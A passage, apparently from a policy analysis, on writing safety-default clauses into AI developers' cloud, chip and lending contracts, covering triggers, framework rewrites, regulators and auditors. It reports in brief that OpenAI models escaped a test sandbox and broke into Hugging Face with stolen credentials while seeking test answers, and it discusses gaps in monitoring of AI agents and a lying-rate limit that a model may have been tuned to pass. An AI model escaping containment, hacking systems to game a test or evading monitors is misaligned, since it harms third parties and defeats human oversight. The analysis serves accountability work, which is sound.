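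Licences to cloud platforms could matter more. A platform such as Amazon's sells a developer's models to its own customers, so when it stops offering an untested model, many people lose access to it. A landlord that takes back a data centre cuts off access much less directly. The platform could also withdraw only the untested model and keep selling the others, which would cost both companies less than ending the licence. But the developer could still offer the model through other channels, such as its own website, unless the other contracts also stopped it. The October exhibits, as Rijo describes them, don't include a licence of this kind, so a drafter would have to ask the developer for its terms.

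### Chips on credit

Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom as well as renting finished data centres. Broadcom has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion to pay the rent on the chips. When a quarterly payment falls due, Anthropic can issue Broadcom a note promising to pay later, instead of paying cash. Interest is added to the debt every quarter.

The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. On a $1 billion note with quarterly compounding, Anthropic would owe about $136 million in interest after a year instead of about $93 million. Because the higher rate depends on when Anthropic issues the note, a breach makes new borrowing more expensive but does not necessarily change the cost of existing debt. A drafter could add missed safety evaluations to the events that start a Breach Period, so that missing one would raise Anthropic's borrowing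 costs without depriving it of its chips.

Broadcom and Anthropic's other backers already make commitments that are conditional on the company's growth. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic's planned expansion to about 3.5 gigawatts of Broadcom-supplied computing depends on the company's success, according to a summary of Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). These precedents help a little because they show that suppliers will make money or chips conditional on something other than payment. But accountants can check a revenue target fairly easily and have no comparable way to check the quality of an evaluation.

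A second arrangement puts more companies between Anthropic and its chips. In October 2026 a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced a $63 billion deal to buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) explains the structure:

1. A new company, set up for this purpose, borrows the money and buys the chips.
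2. Anthropic leases the chips from that company.
3. The banks arrange the first-lien loans, which have first claim on the company's assets, and Blackstone provides the committed second-lien loans, which come next in line.
4. Broadcom supports the value of the chips up to an amount equal to the first-lien loans.

If a safety default ended the lease, the new company would need another customer for the chips. If it couldn't find one at a good price, Broadcom would probably have to cover much of the first-lien lenders' loss, and Blackstone would have less protection. Both would want a say in any clause that made the lease easier to end. Broadcom's position would be particularly awkward because it sells the chips, lends Anthropic money to rent chips and would bear some of the loss if Anthropic stopped renting them. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026),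 citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that the Broadcom loan creates potential conflicts of interest.

### When the provider has borrowed against the contract

CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy its servers, and its lenders look closely at who will rent them. One of its loan agreements, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, lists the March 2025 contract with OpenAI among the defined terms. When a loan relies on one customer's payments, lenders commonly require early repayment if that customer's contract ends, or count that as an event of default unless the borrower finds a replacement in time.

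A safety clause could therefore hurt a company that did nothing wrong. Suppose OpenAI skips an evaluation and CoreWeave terminates their contract. CoreWeave loses the income it was using to repay its lenders, and if that counts as a default under the loan, the lenders can demand their money back. If CoreWeave's other loans have cross-default clauses, those lenders could demand repayment too. CoreWeave would know this, so it would probably overlook the skipped evaluation.

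CoreWeave has some protection against losing a customer. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reported that Nvidia has agreed, until 2032, to buy any capacity CoreWeave's customers don't use. But that agreement is worth less than a third as much as OpenAI's contracts, so it might not be enough if OpenAI left altogether.

A drafter has two main ways to deal with this. The clause could give the provider and its lenders several months to find a new customer before the contract ends, though this would slow the response. Or it could replace termination with a suspension, during which the developer would keep paying for servers it could not use and the provider could repay its lenders as usual. Suspension looks better for a safety breach, because it takes effect quickly and the parties can reverse it once the developer has run the missing test.

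### Where the clause would add most

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $475 billion on cloud computing, Kahn reports, and it owes much of that regardless of how much it uses. The SpaceX agreements account for up to $120.5 billion, or about a quarter. Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for about $269 billion, and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, for up to $86 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an earlier draft of the filing that listed $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft.

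The drafter should find out whether each supplier can terminate its contract without giving a reason. If it can, as SpaceX can, a cross-default clause would mainly spare it the notice period. If the supplier is bound for years, the clause could give it a new right to terminate, and the developer would have much more to fear from a breach. But a developer that depends on one supplier for years will also resist such a clause the most. OpenAI, for example, got CoreWeave to give up even the ordinary right to terminate for acceptable-use violations.

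A safety covenant can be useful even in a contract that is easy to leave, mostly because of its effect on a longer contract. If SpaceX left Anthropic after giving 90 days' ordinary notice, a cross-default clause in Amazon's contract would not apply, because giving notice is not a default. But if the SpaceX agreement contained a safety covenant and Anthropic broke it, Amazon's clause could refer to that event of default. SpaceX might not bother to send a default notice when it could leave without proving anything, so Amazon's clause should not depend on SpaceX having terminated.

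### Could a developer escape its bills by breaking its promise?

A developer that has agreed to buy too much computing power might want its suppliers to terminate its contracts. Suppose it pays $100 million a month for servers, with thirty months left on the contract, and the market price falls to $60 million a month. If it could get the contract terminated by skipping a safety evaluation and then rent the same servers elsewhere, it would save $1.2 billion.

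The simplest protection is to let only the supplier terminate over a breach by the developer. A supplier earning $40 million a month above the market price would waive the breach and keep collecting. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave works this way, since a party can terminate over the other side's breach but not its own. The protection fails if the contract ends automatically, for instance when a safety certificate expires, because a developer could then escape by letting the certificate lapse. The supplier should therefore have to choose termination.

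Sometimes a supplier will want to terminate even though prices have fallen, perhaps because it fears for its reputation. The clause should then make the developer pay for leaving:

> If the Provider terminates for a Safety Default, the Developer shall pay the fees for the remaining term, less the amount the Provider earns by reletting the capacity.

In the example, the remaining fees are $3 billion and the supplier can lease the servers to someone else for $1.8 billion. The developer owes the $1.2 billion difference, which is the amount it hoped to save. CoreWeave's contract also reduces what OpenAI owes by whatever CoreWeave earns from reselling the capacity. However, the legible text provides for an exit payment only when CoreWeave terminates over unpaid bills. A drafter who borrows this provision should extend it to safety defaults. Otherwise, a developer that skips a test could owe less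 than one that misses a payment.

Suspension creates the same temptation on a smaller scale. OpenAI normally stops paying while CoreWeave suspends the service, which would suit a developer with idle servers. But OpenAI has to keep paying if a court or regulator requires the suspension solely because OpenAI broke the agreement. Developers should also have to keep paying during a safety suspension.

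Exit payments may also be too large to collect. The share sale in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) would raise roughly $56–63 billion for the company before expenses. That is about half of what the earlier draft showed it owing Google alone, though Google could presumably rent much of the capacity to others. If several suppliers terminated at once when prices were low, Anthropic might be unable to pay them all. A supplier might then do better to continue the contract and charge more for it, as Broadcom can when it lends during a Breach Period.

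## Choosing the safety event that triggers default

The drafter next has to choose which safety event counts as a default. In a loan, a missed payment is easy to prove and is usually a sign that the borrower is in financial trouble, but few safety events are both as easy to prove and as good a sign of an underlying problem.

In October 2024, for example, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the wording of its own policy in the policy's first year. It finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with tests it thought were better, arguably without making a required change to the policy. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

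Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. A landlord could have proved the three-day delay from the dates alone, but the delay hardly mattered. The weak tests could have mattered a great deal because they might make a dangerous model look safe, but a landlord would probably have learned of them only from Anthropic.

The table compares five possible triggers. A good trigger lets a developer avoid default by keeping its promises, but not by rewriting them, choosing a friendly auditor or hiding an accident.

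| Trigger | How precise it is | How far the developer controls it | How closely it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the developer's own framework | High for deadlines, low for judgments about risk | The developer writes the text and often interprets it | Depends on the duty |
| Weakening or withdrawal of the framework | High for withdrawal, low for "weakening" in general | Completely | Loosely, since conduct may not change |
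| A regulator's or court's finding | High if there is a written decision | Little, though it can appeal or settle | Often well, but late |
| Loss of an outside auditor's approval | High | Partly, if it chooses and pays the auditor | Depends on what the auditor checks |
| A serious incident | Moderate if the contract lists the harms | Partly, and it may be able to hide one | Closely, but the harm may already have happened |

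### Checkable duties and matters of judgment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mixes duties that an outsider could check with decisions that Anthropic reserves for itself. Google's and xAI's frameworks do the same. Gallagher quotes or describes parts of both in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

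| Developer | Wording or rule | Type | What a landlord would have to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Checkable | The dates of two reports |
| Anthropic | Unredacted reports go to "at least 200" employees | Checkable | Who received the report, from internal records |
| xAI (August 2025) | No deployment of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a named test | Checkable | The score, and whether the rule covers that model |
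| Google | Evaluate after "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Judgment | Whether an improvement is meaningful or material |
| Anthropic | Explain whether risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | Judgment, though the explanation must exist | Whether the explanation is any good |
| Anthropic | Two executives make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" | Judgment | Little, once the executives have decided |

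Anthropic published a Risk Report in August 2026, so a landlord could check the company's website to see whether the next one appears by February 2027.

Anthropic's current policy doesn't name the evaluations that will decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. A drafter who wants a test before every release should therefore write it into the contract:

> The Developer shall not release a Covered Model until it has completed the tests in Schedule 1 and recorded the results.

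Crossing a capability threshold would be a poor trigger. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

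The threshold for automated AI research has a numerical test, but people still disagree about it. A developer can meet the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, models normally improve ninefold a year in effective scale (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). At double the speed, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold improvement.

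In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean about a 76-fold improvement instead of 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

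On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before stated that its newest model had not met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. It's unclear whether this requirement applies if the company has met the threshold but none of its models has.

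A clause triggered by crossing a threshold would also penalise a developer for admitting that its model had crossed it. The person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't believe the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The default should be a failure to do what the framework requires once a model crosses the threshold.

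### Three alleged breaches

Outsiders have accused several developers of breaking their frameworks. As of December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled publicly on the cases below.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Outside commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was clear.

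The dispute with Google is about what counts as a new model. That same month, Google updated a mode of Gemini 3 called Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further evaluations before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

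xAI had a numerical limit, but this didn't prevent a dispute either. A week after publishing the 50% limit on lying, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%, just inside the limit. That might reflect a real improvement, or it might mean that xAI had adjusted the model until it passed.

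A contract could prevent some of these arguments by defining a Covered Model as any new or updated model, including one offered as a mode of an existing product or for a single purpose such as coding. It should also state that the developer's interpretation of an ambiguous duty doesn't bind the counterparty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) let the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, settle unintended ambiguities, so a contract that copied the whole document would give them the same power over the counterparty.

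### When the developer rewrites its framework

A clause can refer to a dated version of the framework, follow whichever version is current, or treat a weakening of the framework as a default. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is a good test of all three because the company removed some important promises and added others.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models without adequate safeguards | A commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" | Delays promised only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
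| Protecting models from theft by governments | Required for models that dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended to the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain in writing how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No separate threshold at this level |
| Public reporting | Summaries of safety reports when it deploys a model | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models too |

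Suppose a landlord had signed a lease in January 2026 that required Anthropic to follow version 2.2. That version had a footnote under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, and it let Anthropic's board approve changes to the policy. Unless the lease excluded both provisions, Anthropic might still have been able to weaken the stronger promises that the landlord kept on paper after the February rewrite.

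A fixed version can also prevent improvements. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its evaluation interval from three months to six, saying the shorter deadline had encouraged frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the rewrite's lead author, similarly defends dropping old requirements that he felt were "distorting our safety efforts". A landlord need not accept this argument, but it should be able to approve a better test without renegotiating the whole lease.

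Fixed versions of a developer's safety commitments become harder to manage when the developer has several contracts. An Anthropic cloud agreement signed in January 2026 would have used version 2.2, while a licence signed in June would have used version 3.3. If both contracts had cross-default clauses, Anthropic would have needed to satisfy both versions to avoid defaulting on either.

A clause that follows the current version avoids this problem, but the developer could then loosen its obligations without warning. Anthropic used to promise to publish changes before they took effect, but version 3.4 allows it to publish them on the day they take effect. Such a contract should therefore require notice, perhaps thirty days, so that the counterparty can object before a change applies.

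Treating any weakening as a default sounds like a good compromise until someone has to decide what counts. Anthropic's five versions from 2026 would have been hard to classify:

| Version | Main changes | Did it weaken the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February | Dropped the general promise to pause, added Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals | Yes on pausing, no on reporting |
| 3.1, April | Clarified that the research threshold means doubling the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers | Arguably, since the pace of progress is harder to double |
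| 3.2, April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | No |
| 3.3, May | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | An expert would have to judge |
| 3.4, July | Required unredacted reports to reach at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, but also required disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

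Informed readers also disagreed about version 3.0 as a whole. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive, partly because of the new reports and partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also noted that the company had kept its existing protections and weakened only its promises about stronger ones.

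A company that weakens its written commitments doesn't always become less cautious. Nine months after Anthropic removed its promise to pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A counterparty may still prefer a promise to a voluntary delay, because the company can end the delay whenever it likes.

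The most practical solution is probably to list the promises that matter and protect only those:

> It is an Event of Default if the Developer withdraws its Safety Framework, or removes or loosens a Protected Commitment in Schedule 2, without the Counterparty's written consent.

For Anthropic, Schedule 2 might include the deadline for Risk Reports, the yearly outside review and the promise to maintain its current protections against biological weapons. It should leave out the goals on Anthropic's public roadmap, which the company describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic also removes these goals once it achieves them, so a clause that treated every deletion as a weakening would penalise the company for meeting them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company removed a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, after meeting it almost three months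 early.

### What a court or regulator could find

If the trigger is a written finding that the developer broke the law, the counterparty would not have to prove the breach. Three sets of rules could lead to such a finding. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the largest frontier developers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

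| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key dates | Signed September 2025, in force since 1 January 2026 | Signed December 2025, in force from 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025; the AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish one and comply with it | Publish one and comply with it | Write one, apply it and keep it up to date |
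| Reports on models | Publish a report when releasing a new frontier model | Similar | Normally send a safety report to the EU's AI Office before putting a covered model on the market |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |

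A finding of violation may concern a different framework from the one the counterparties have in mind. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, and Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, California might have no violation to find, and a clause that depended on a finding would not be triggered.

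The size of a fine, like the size of a debt, is a poor guide to how serious a breach is. The drafter should specify which breaches of statutory duty trigger default, regardless of the fine.

Timing is a bigger weakness. A court case can take years, and US regulators often settle without the company admitting anything. The contract should state whether a settlement counts and whether an appeal suspends the default. It should also cover any law that replaces SB 53. A bipartisan draft bill released in June 2026 would override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years, according to Spencer Fane, and a clause that referred only to SB 53 could then lose its trigger.

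### The Commerce Department's letter

In June 2026, the US government acted against Anthropic much faster than a court could have, but it didn't publish the reasons that would have made its action a good trigger for default. Amazon researchers had bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting Fable or its Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order also covered giving access to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and couldn't verify its users' nationalities that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone.

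Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests produced the same results with less capable models, and that more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated. The government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis when Just Security analysed the case. A Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

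Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. Its letter of 30 June referred to three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for its models
- to inform the government of malicious activity

Only the duty to inform comes close to being checkable, and the detailed terms remain secret. Commerce can reconsider the controls if Anthropic breaks a commitment or "should circumstances change". It has set no criteria for doing so and has not promised notice, a hearing or an appeal. If the controls returned, a cloud provider might not be able to tell whether Anthropic had broken a commitment or the government had changed its mind. A clause triggered by the return of the controls could therefore put Anthropic in default even if it had kept every commitment.

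The June order shows how much the wording would matter. A clause covering any government restriction on a model would have applied on 12 June. With a ten-day cure period, Anthropic's counterparties could have ended their contracts on 22 June, eight days before the government lifted the controls. They could not have done so with a thirty-day cure period, because the controls were lifted before it would have run out.

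Amazon's role raises another difficulty. As one of Anthropic's suppliers, it could have used such a clause to terminate because of its own researchers' discovery. Barring Amazon from using the clause would discourage it from reporting dangerous flaws. A better rule would require a published finding that Anthropic had broken a specified duty, made after the company had a chance to respond:

> A Regulatory Finding is a final written decision, with published reasons, that the Developer breached a duty in Schedule 3.

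Under this rule, the counterparties could not have acted on the June order, even if the danger had been real. The contract could give them a separate right to suspend a model while a government restriction lasts, without treating the developer as in default.

### Losing an auditor's approval

An auditor's decision can be precise but show little about danger. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A developer could pass by publishing each report on time, even if the reports were wrong. OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation has a similar weakness. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the proposal's yearly independent audits would test whether a company had followed its own framework, not whether its public reports were complete.

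More approvals of this kind may soon be available, since several developers have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. The contract should distinguish between the reasons a developer might lose an approval. If the auditor finds a breach, or resigns because the developer has denied it access to records, the counterparties have cause for concern. If the auditor closes or falls behind, the developer should have time to find a replacement.

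The contract also has to give the auditor a yes-or-no question. METR concluded that Anthropic's risk was low and that the company had plausibly crossed its threshold. Those findings help a reader understand the risk, but a landlord could not tell from them whether Anthropic had passed. A better question would be whether the developer completed every test in Schedule 1 before release, though it covers much less.

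### Serious incidents

Among the five triggers, a serious incident gives the most direct evidence of danger, but often too late to prevent harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Spencer Fane, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had not been told to do any of this.

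A clause that borrowed SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident might not have covered the break-in. The definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and the theft of a model that leads to death or injury. None of these seems to have happened. The definition also includes a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI could argue that its models exploited a flaw without deceiving anyone. The other side could argue that the exception for evaluations doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed this one to test hacking skills, not to see whether the models would escape.

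US lawmakers have found such definitions hard to write in other fields too. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyberattacks, but Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents they must report. A contract can be narrower and could list events such as the theft of a model's weights, a model's unauthorised entry into someone else's computers, or a death that investigators attribute to a model's help with a weapon.

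The list should exclude incidents that the counterparty caused. If thieves steal a model because a landlord left its data centre unlocked, the landlord shouldn't be able to end the lease over the theft. A careful developer can also suffer an incident, especially if it tests its models harder than its rivals do.

Any incident trigger gives the developer a reason to keep quiet. Spencer Fane advises customers to seek graduated remedies for events that include a developer's admission that it lost control of a model. A developer could avoid that trigger by admitting nothing. Hiding the July incident might have been difficult, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, but an escape that stayed within the developer's own network would be easier to conceal. The drafter could make silence the default instead:

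> It is an Event of Default if the Developer fails to report a Listed Incident to the Counterparty within 72 hours of discovering it.

A developer that reported an incident promptly would then face an investigation and perhaps a temporary suspension of the model, but its other contracts would not be in default. If it hid the incident, all the linked counterparties could act once they found out.

### Combining the triggers

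A drafter can use several triggers and give each a narrow job:

> Each of the following is a Safety Default:
>
> (a) releasing a Covered Model before completing the tests in Schedule 1;
>
> (b) withdrawing the Safety Framework, or removing or loosening a Protected Commitment, without consent;
>
> (c) failing to report a Listed Incident within 72 hours; or
>
> (d) a Regulatory Finding against the Developer.

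Counterparties could check most of this from published documents, the developer's records and the dates of its releases. No item covers a missed deadline for a Risk Report, but the drafter could add one with its own cure period. The lack of an auditor's approval is not a default here, but an auditor could confirm that the developer completed the tests in Schedule 1.

The combined clause still wouldn't cover a developer that ran every listed test badly and then decided the risk was acceptable. Adding "or fails to assess risk adequately" would formally cover this case, but the landlord and the developer would then need someone they both trusted to decide what was adequate.

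## Deciding who establishes that a breach has happened

A bank can prove a missed payment from its own records, and the borrower's bank holds matching ones, so the two sides rarely argue about whether the money arrived. A landlord that suspects a developer of skipping an evaluation has no comparable records. The lease therefore has to name a body to decide whether a breach has happened, and most candidates either lack evidence or have a reason to misread it.

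### Why a safety breach is harder to prove

The developer holds most of the evidence of a breach, and sometimes even the developer hasn't noticed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors tested the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs. Anthropic overlooked these platforms in its February Risk Report and disclosed the gap in August. Whether the gap broke a commitment would depend on how a contract described the safeguards, but a counterparty could hardly have raised the question before the disclosure.

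The harm may also never become visible. Anthropic used another model to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. A creditor notices a missed payment because it is short of money, but a landlord relying on visible damage would have noticed nothing here.

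Even when outsiders see the test results, they may disagree about what the results show. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%. Anthropic followed up with five employees who first gave a different answer. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

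METR found the evidence in the report inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, because other evidence also suggested the risk was very low. If a lease required an "adequate risk assessment", the landlord could cite the inadequate evidence to claim a breach, while the developer could cite METR's agreement with the conclusion to deny one.

### Comparing the candidates

| Determining body | Access to evidence | Independence | Speed | Cost | Likely error |
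|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, by certificate | The best, though it can overlook problems | None | Days | Low | Misses breaches |
| The counterparty | Poor | None, since it may profit from a finding | Days | Low | Finds breaches when it wants to leave and ignores them when it doesn't |
| An outside auditor | Whatever the developer allows | Partial if the developer chooses and pays it | Weeks or months | High | Misses what it wasn't shown |
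| A regulator | Legal powers to demand records, but few experts | Independent of the developer, less so of politics | Hours for an emergency order, years for a court case | Low for the parties | Usually fails to act, occasionally overreacts |
| An arbitrator or expert panel | Whatever the contract lets it demand | Good if both sides choose the members | A month to more than a year | High, but only when there is a dispute | Misses breaches that nobody brings to it |

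### The developer's own certificate

When borrowers send accounts to their lenders, they commonly include a certificate in which a finance officer confirms that the firm is not in default. An AI developer could similarly certify that it is meeting its safety commitments. Certification costs little, and a false certificate can have legal consequences. California's SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

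That exception shows that a certificate can't catch a failure the signer doesn't know about. In February, an Anthropic officer could have certified in good faith that the biological filters were working. Commercial pressure can also distort a company's view of its own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites Boeing's 737 MAX, whose crashes followed excessive reliance on the manufacturer's self-certification.

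A certificate is more useful if it covers facts that someone else can check later:

> Before releasing a Covered Model, a senior officer shall certify the date on which the Developer completed each test in Schedule 1 and attach the test logs.

The counterparty could compare the certificate with an earlier plan. Belfield (2025) argues in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that developers already know before training starts who will evaluate the model and how long they will have. If the developer had to hand over that plan in advance, the recipient would have reason to question a certificate showing three days of testing instead of the planned six weeks. The plan might reveal a release date to competitors, so an auditor may be a safer recipient than a cloud provider that builds its own models.

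### A counterparty's "reasonable belief"

A cloud provider runs the developer's models on its machines, but it can see only some of the evidence needed to establish a breach. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a provider can probably tell from billing records and basic technical data whether a developer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing power the job uses. Without direct access to the developer's code and data, it can't tell whether the developer ran a particular evaluation. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI generally forbids CoreWeave to look at that data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let developers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but this needs more research.

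A counterparty would therefore depend heavily on outsiders. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control of a model. Anyone can check whether a document is on a website, but it is harder to establish that the developer's framework required the document by that date.

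Some drafters would avoid the problem by lowering the standard of proof:

> The Provider may terminate if it reasonably believes that a Safety Default has occurred.

Under this wording, a provider could have sent OpenAI a termination notice on the day the article appeared. The provider would have needed only reasonable grounds for thinking that OpenAI had broken a commitment. The termination might still have stood if the accusation later turned out to be wrong.

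Speed is valuable if a developer is about to release something dangerous, but a provider that could rent its servers to someone else at a higher price has a financial incentive to believe the accusation. Some providers also compete with their customers. Google, for example, supplies computing power to Anthropic and sells rival models.

Lenders have long used similar wording. Some loans let the lender demand early repayment when it "deems itself insecure". The Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted with variations, allows this only if the lender honestly believes that the borrower may not pay or perform. The borrower must prove that the lender lacked that belief, which is difficult because a pretext looks much like a sincere worry. The rule may not cover cloud contracts.

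A reasonable belief would work better as a reason to investigate:

> If the Provider reasonably believes that a Safety Default has occurred, it may require the Auditor to investigate. The Provider shall pay for the investigation if the Auditor finds no Safety Default.

The provider could still act quickly on a newspaper story, but it couldn't end the contract until someone else had looked at the evidence. Making the provider pay for an investigation that finds no breach would discourage it from requesting one without good grounds. The cost shouldn't be so high that a small licensee could never afford to request an investigation.

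### What outside auditors can check in 2026

Auditors got much more access to developers in 2026, but no developer appears to have published a full outside audit of its compliance with its own framework. The closest examples each cover only one argument or one system.

METR reviewed only one section of Anthropic's February report, and the review took just over seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April. Anthropic gave it a private supplement and more detail about the survey, and had answered more than two dozen questions during an earlier review. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees. It also said it lacked the expertise to examine closely whether automated AI research would become dangerous before automated work in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. An auditor with that gap could confirm that a developer had run a biological-weapons test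 but might not be able to judge the test's quality.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks at OpenAI examining how it monitors its own AI agents. Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026) reports that up to 25% of the traffic from agents using GPT-5.5-class or stronger models went unmonitored. A contract could use a figure like this because a clause can compare it with a limit. However, OpenAI redacted large parts of the 61-page audit report, and only a summary is public.

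Access can also shrink after an audit begins. In November, OpenAI invited Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, to send six evaluators for four months. Apollo's head of research then complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). A contract should describe the auditor's access in advance, because a developer that can narrow the audit can also influence its result.

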